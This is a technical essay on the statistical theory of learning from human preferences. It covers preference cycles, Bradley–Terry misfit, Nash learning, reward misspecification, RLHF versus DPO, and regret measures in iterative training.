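Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, known as the Condorcet paradox. A reward function that agreed with the majority on every pair would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority implies a reward difference of log 2, or 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero for any reward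 function.

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses the same reward, so the best regularised policy is the reference policy. If nobody compares A with C, the fit gives A a reward 0.69 higher than B's, and B a reward 0.69 higher than C's. It predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two-thirds actually prefer C. Leaving out a different pair would give a different response the highest reward.

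Majority preferences that form a cycle, so that each response loses to some other, undermine the regret proofs in two places. The proofs assume that the reward estimate approaches one true reward as data accumulate, whichever policy wrote the responses. With cyclic preferences, the estimate approaches a different function for each mixture of response pairs, and the mixture changes as the policy learns. Regret is also measured against a best policy, but no single response is best when a majority always prefers another.

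Liu and colleagues proved that, when there are no ties, some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also showed that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also proved that, for a fixed panel of at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle among n responses approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

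That theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it sounds. It assumes that each labeler's ranking comes from a random model in which response i beats response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where the λs are fixed positive weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards log λ. The cycles arise because the majority vote of a small panel is noisy. A reward model trained on choices from many such labelers could still recover the rewards.

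The evidence of preference cycles is more direct for language models, which some laboratories use as judges in place of people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that models' preferences were still significantly inconsistent after controlling for system prompts, option order and option labels. Neither result shows how often people's preferences form cycles.

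The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, the model is wrong, although a reward function can still put the three in the right order. More generally, a test that rejects the model makes inconsistent preferences likely but doesn't prove them, because the cyclic part of the preferences may be too small to outweigh the consistent part (Singh and Davidov, 2026, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*).

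### Disagreement without a cycle

Pooling can mislead even with two responses. Suppose that 70% of users assign a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B, while the other 30% assign 0 to A and 5 to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group almost never does, so A wins 51% of all comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore ranks A slightly higher, although the average reward is 0.7 for A and 1.5 for B. Whether B is the better choice depends on whether reward differences measure how much people care. In this model, a large difference shows that a person chooses consistently, which may not mean that they care more.

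One fix is to learn a separate reward for each user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies a common design in which all users share one set of learned features and each user has their own weights for them. In the three-way cycle, such a model could give each third of the population its favorite response. Kang proves that greedy learning has bounded regret, measured on each user's top-ranked response, if the users are diverse enough. Roughly, their weights must cover every feature direction that could change someone's best response. Without this diversity, the paper proves a lower bound on regret that grows logarithmically.

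However, the diversity condition appears to follow from the paper's other assumptions. Like Kang's earlier paper, it assumes that each user's best response beats all others by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner might fit. If a wrong set of features gives every user almost the same rewards as the right set, this margin already ensures that both sets pick the same best response for each user. The evidence that personalisation helps in practice is mixed, and Kang cites studies in which ordinary pooled models matched or beat personalised ones.

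### Replacing the reward with a game

The other repair, often called Nash learning from human feedback, models the probability that one response beats another and doesn't assume any reward. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

In the three-way cycle, the solution without a KL penalty is a policy that gives each response a third of the time, and it wins half its comparisons against any opponent. A policy that always gave A would win only a third of its comparisons against one that always gave C.

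A policy that is hard to beat may not have the highest average win rate. Consider a cycle in which response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. Counting a response against itself as 50%, A wins 60% on average, C wins 50% and B wins 40%. The equilibrium policy chooses C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each, because choosing A more often would make the policy easier for C to beat.

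Liu and colleagues argue that this approach protects minority preferences. They show that, without ties, the unpenalised solution mixes responses exactly when no single response beats every other. A response that beats each rival with just 51% of the vote therefore gets all the probability, which leaves the minority unprotected. Even in the symmetric cycle, each person gets their favorite response only a third of the time, because the policy uses the same probabilities regardless of who is asking.

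Representing a cycle is easy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that turn each response into a vector and score pairs so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign. For example, A, B and C can be arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart and 0.89 long, with a pair's score equal to the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Each response then scores 0.69 against the next, which gives the two-thirds majorities above.

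A model that scores pairs of responses is harder to learn and optimise than one that scores each response separately. Lee and colleagues use a score of the form φ(A)ᵀ Θ φ(B), where φ lists d features and Θ is a matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. With 100 features, Θ has 4,950 free entries, compared with 100 weights for a linear reward. Greedy sampling keeps its fast rate with this model, but its regret bound includes a factor of d⁴, which is 100 million for 100 features. Their second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its bound can be better when there are many features and Θ has low rank, but its regret grows as √T.

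The optimal policy is also harder to compute. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π⋆(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(η · w(y)),

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response from π⋆ itself. In ordinary RLHF, the reward on the right-hand side is already known, but here it depends on the answer. The obvious method is to guess a policy, compute its win probabilities and repeat. By the stability condition of Chen, He and colleagues, this never settles on the symmetric three-way cycle once η exceeds about 10, so the learner needs a more careful method in every round.

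### Models that cannot represent the answer

Even if one reward function explains every choice, the reward model may be unable to represent it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They measure the problem by ζ, which is the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward function in the learner's class. Their optimistic algorithm fits rewards by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty that includes ζ. Ignoring constants, its KL-regularised regret is at most

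η · (d · log(N · T/δ) + T · ζ²),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate reward functions. With ζ = 0, this is the earlier logarithmic bound.

In the realizable case, fitting more data eventually removes the error, but here an error of up to ζ can remain in every round. The KL penalty reduces its effect because the loss grows with the square of the error. At η = 1, an error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 per round to the bound. At InstructGPT's η = 50, the same error adds 0.5 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the extra term at 0.01 would then require an error of about 0.014.

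The definition of ζ is very demanding because a single response can determine it. If the reward model has to give the same score to two responses with rewards 0 and 1, then ζ is at least 0.5, even if the policy would never write either one. For tasks with H steps, the extra term becomes η · H³ · T · ζ². With 100 steps, η = 1 and an error of only 0.01, this term adds 100 per episode, the highest total reward possible when each step earns at most 1. Hong and colleagues also assume that feedback comes as numerical rewards instead of comparisons and, in their main results, that ζ is known. They leave errors measured on the policy's own responses, and errors with heavy tails, to future work.

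### RLHF or DPO when a model is too small?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation, but with model classes that may be too small. They use "RLHF" to mean the pipeline with a separate reward model, and judge each policy by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class is too small |
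|---|---|---|
| **Reward class contains the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie | RLHF does at least as well, and online DPO may not catch up |
| **Reward class is too small** | DPO does at least as well | Either can win |

When both classes are too small but equally expressive, RLHF and offline DPO tie, and on some problems online DPO beats both.

DPO can do worse than RLHF when the policy model is too small, even if the reward model is not. For example, suppose ten responses are equally likely under the reference policy: one excellent (reward 10), five decent (reward 3) and four worthless (reward 0). The policy has a single adjustable weight. Raising it favors the excellent response and, almost as strongly, the worthless ones, while lowering it favors the decent ones. With β = 1, RLHF raises the weight until the policy nearly always gives the excellent response, which yields an objective value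 of about 7.7. DPO fits the weight to the 45 possible pairs, of which 20 compare a decent response with a worthless one and only nine include the excellent one. The best fit lowers the weight, and the objective stays below 3. New responses sampled from that policy would include the excellent one even less often.

When the reward class is too small, RLHF loses information in its first stage and can't recover it, while DPO fits the policy to the choices directly. Reward models are often smaller than policies (OpenAI, for example, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion), but this alone doesn't give DPO the advantage, because the policy's task is harder. A reward model scores finished responses, whereas a policy has to estimate after every token how well the possible continuations are likely to turn out. The same size of network may therefore be enough for the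 reward and too small for the policy.

Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. In their two-token task, only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, reward learning can reach a squared error of order k · log d / n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because the policy's target mixes the reward with the reference policy and is no longer sparse. They cite a finding that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features can be enough for a useful reward model. If 5% of 4,096 features are used, the ratio of the two error rates is about 2.4, ignoring constants.

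That result needs an estimator that searches over sets of features, which is infeasible when there are many features. The efficient alternative has an error bound of order √(k · log d / n). This bound is larger than d/n in the range of n for which Shi and colleagues prove DPO's lower bound, so their theorem doesn't show that the efficient method has an advantage in that range.

Shi and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When RLHF used that model directly and half the policy's layers were frozen, RLHF outperformed online DPO. When only the last layers of the reward model were trainable but the whole policy was, online DPO did better. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models also learned preferences better than DPO as data became scarcer. These results match the theory, but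 the models are small and each condition has only three seeds. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO originally outperformed PPO because the reward model in that test was weak.

### Optimisation that stops early

Theorems on greedy sampling assume that the learner finds the best-fitting reward and then the exact regularised policy in every round. In practice, a laboratory takes a limited number of gradient steps on a network whose weights are shared across prompts. If each policy falls short of the exact one by 0.01, this adds 10,000 to the regret over a million rounds, while the logarithm of a million is only about 14. To keep regret logarithmic, the shortfall in round t would have to shrink roughly as 1/t, so the laboratory would have to optimise more precisely as training goes on.

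Inexact training also removes a lower bound on each response's probability. The proofs use the exact formula to show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, every response keeps at least e^(−η) of its reference probability. Gradient steps don't guarantee this. When they make one response less likely, they can do the same to similar responses, including some that the exact policy would favor.

A learner can sample from the exact policy without training the language model by filtering the reference policy's responses, much as SpannerSampling does. With scores between 0 and 1, getting an accepted response takes at most about 2.7 draws on average at η = 1, but could take 5 × 10^21 at η = 50. Fitting the reward exactly is feasible when only the last layer is trained, but isn't guaranteed to be feasible when the whole network is trained.

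Exact optimisation would not always help. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, the exact policy at η = 10 produces the mis-scored, worthless response 98% of the time. An optimiser that stops before finding that response would do much better. The failure of one assumption can therefore partly offset the failure of another, but this can't be relied on because the theorems don't include a rule for when to stop.

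### Which losses matter?

Regret adds up how far each response shown to a rater falls short of the best one. In private training, this loss is small compared with the value of a better final model. Suppose a laboratory buys 20,000 comparisons of two responses each, and every response is a full unit worse than the best. The total loss is 40,000 units. If the comparisons improve the released model by 0.001 units per reply, the gain over 100 million replies is 100,000 units. Such a laboratory should be willing to show raters many bad responses, so final-policy error is a better measure than regret.

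A bound on cumulative regret also guarantees little about the last policy. Regret can total only 1,000 over a million rounds even if the final policy loses a full unit on every reply. The standard way to get a guarantee for a single policy is to release one chosen at random from training. A laboratory would instead test several checkpoints and release the best, but if it tests them with the same reward model, that model's errors can also distort the choice.

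The measure of loss should match how the laboratory will use the model. KL-regularised loss suits a chatbot that samples its replies, while Kang's temperature-zero measure suits a system that ranks candidates and returns the top one. In Kang's simulation with up to 1,000 fixed comparisons, an exponential curve fit the decline in loss on the top-ranked response better than 1/n did (R² of 0.875 against 0.656). This is encouraging for ranking systems, but the simulated problem had only six responses and 25 reward parameters.

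When live users supply the comparisons, cumulative regret is the better measure, but it should count every response a user sees. Wu and Sun's definition does this, while Lee and colleagues count only the policy a laboratory would deploy. Asking for fewer comparisons is also more valuable here than in the theory, because a conversation without a comparison needs only one response.

### Disagreement as a query rule

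Wu and Sun's query rule asks for a comparison only when plausible reward models disagree. They presented it as a practical lesson as well as part of a proof. The DeepMind experiment applied the same principle with its ensemble, and its results are the best evidence that the principle works at scale. But theory did not clearly lead practice here, because Wu and Sun cite an earlier experiment in which active learning reduced the number of labels and improved the reward model, and the DeepMind group had its own line of work on ensembles and randomised exploration.

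PR-LSVI's guarantee does not carry over to the DeepMind ensemble. In PR-LSVI, the size of the noise matches the uncertainty of a linear model, and this noise also steers the policy towards unfamiliar states. Nobody has proved that the spread of the DeepMind ensemble correctly measures uncertainty. The ensemble also only chooses among responses that the policy has already written, so it can't steer the policy towards unfamiliar states.

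### Pairing responses from different policies

Wu and Sun's other practical suggestion was to compare a response from the latest policy with one from an older policy. Many theoretical algorithms make a similar comparison, including the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues and the staged opponents of SE-POPO. The evidence from language models is less favorable. The DeepMind method drew both responses from the current policy, and in the SE-POPO experiments, drawing both from the current policy worked slightly better than drawing one from the starting model.

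A likely reason is that a language model's policy is more random than PR-LSVI's. PR-LSVI's policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, so two runs of it can be nearly identical. A language model writes varied responses to the same prompt, at least until training has made it very predictable. With 16 responses to choose from, a laboratory can find two that differ without keeping an old policy. Two responses from the same model can still be nearly identical, though, as Lambert's pair of ChatGPT responses shows.

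Shi and colleagues analyse PILAF, a subtler way to sample response pairs for online DPO. It sometimes draws both responses from the current policy, and sometimes draws one from a policy pushed further from the reference policy and the other from a policy pulled back towards it. They show that the DPO update then points in nearly the same direction as an update on the true regularised objective. The error bound contains 1/σ′(R_max + δ), where σ′ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve and δ is the largest error in the policy's implied reward differences. With δ = 0.1, raising R_max, the range of rewards, from 1 to 10 makes the bound about 4,600 times as large. PILAF can't correct a policy class that is too small either.

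### Repeating preference optimisation

Anthropic was already using repeated rounds of comparison and training in 2022, before Xiong and colleagues published their theory of iterative preference learning. Theory has since helped to explain why fresh comparisons are useful, and has led to a specific recommendation for how to use them. In the greedy algorithm that Kang analyses, each round refits the reward to all the comparisons so far and computes the new policy from the original reference policy, not the latest one.

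Wolf and colleagues found that this combination worked best in their experiments with small models, and the DeepMind team used it for its periodic baseline. The agreement supports the design, but the regret bound doesn't apply to either experiment. The theorem requires an exact new policy after every comparison, whereas both teams trained neural networks for a limited number of gradient steps and collected comparisons in a few large batches.
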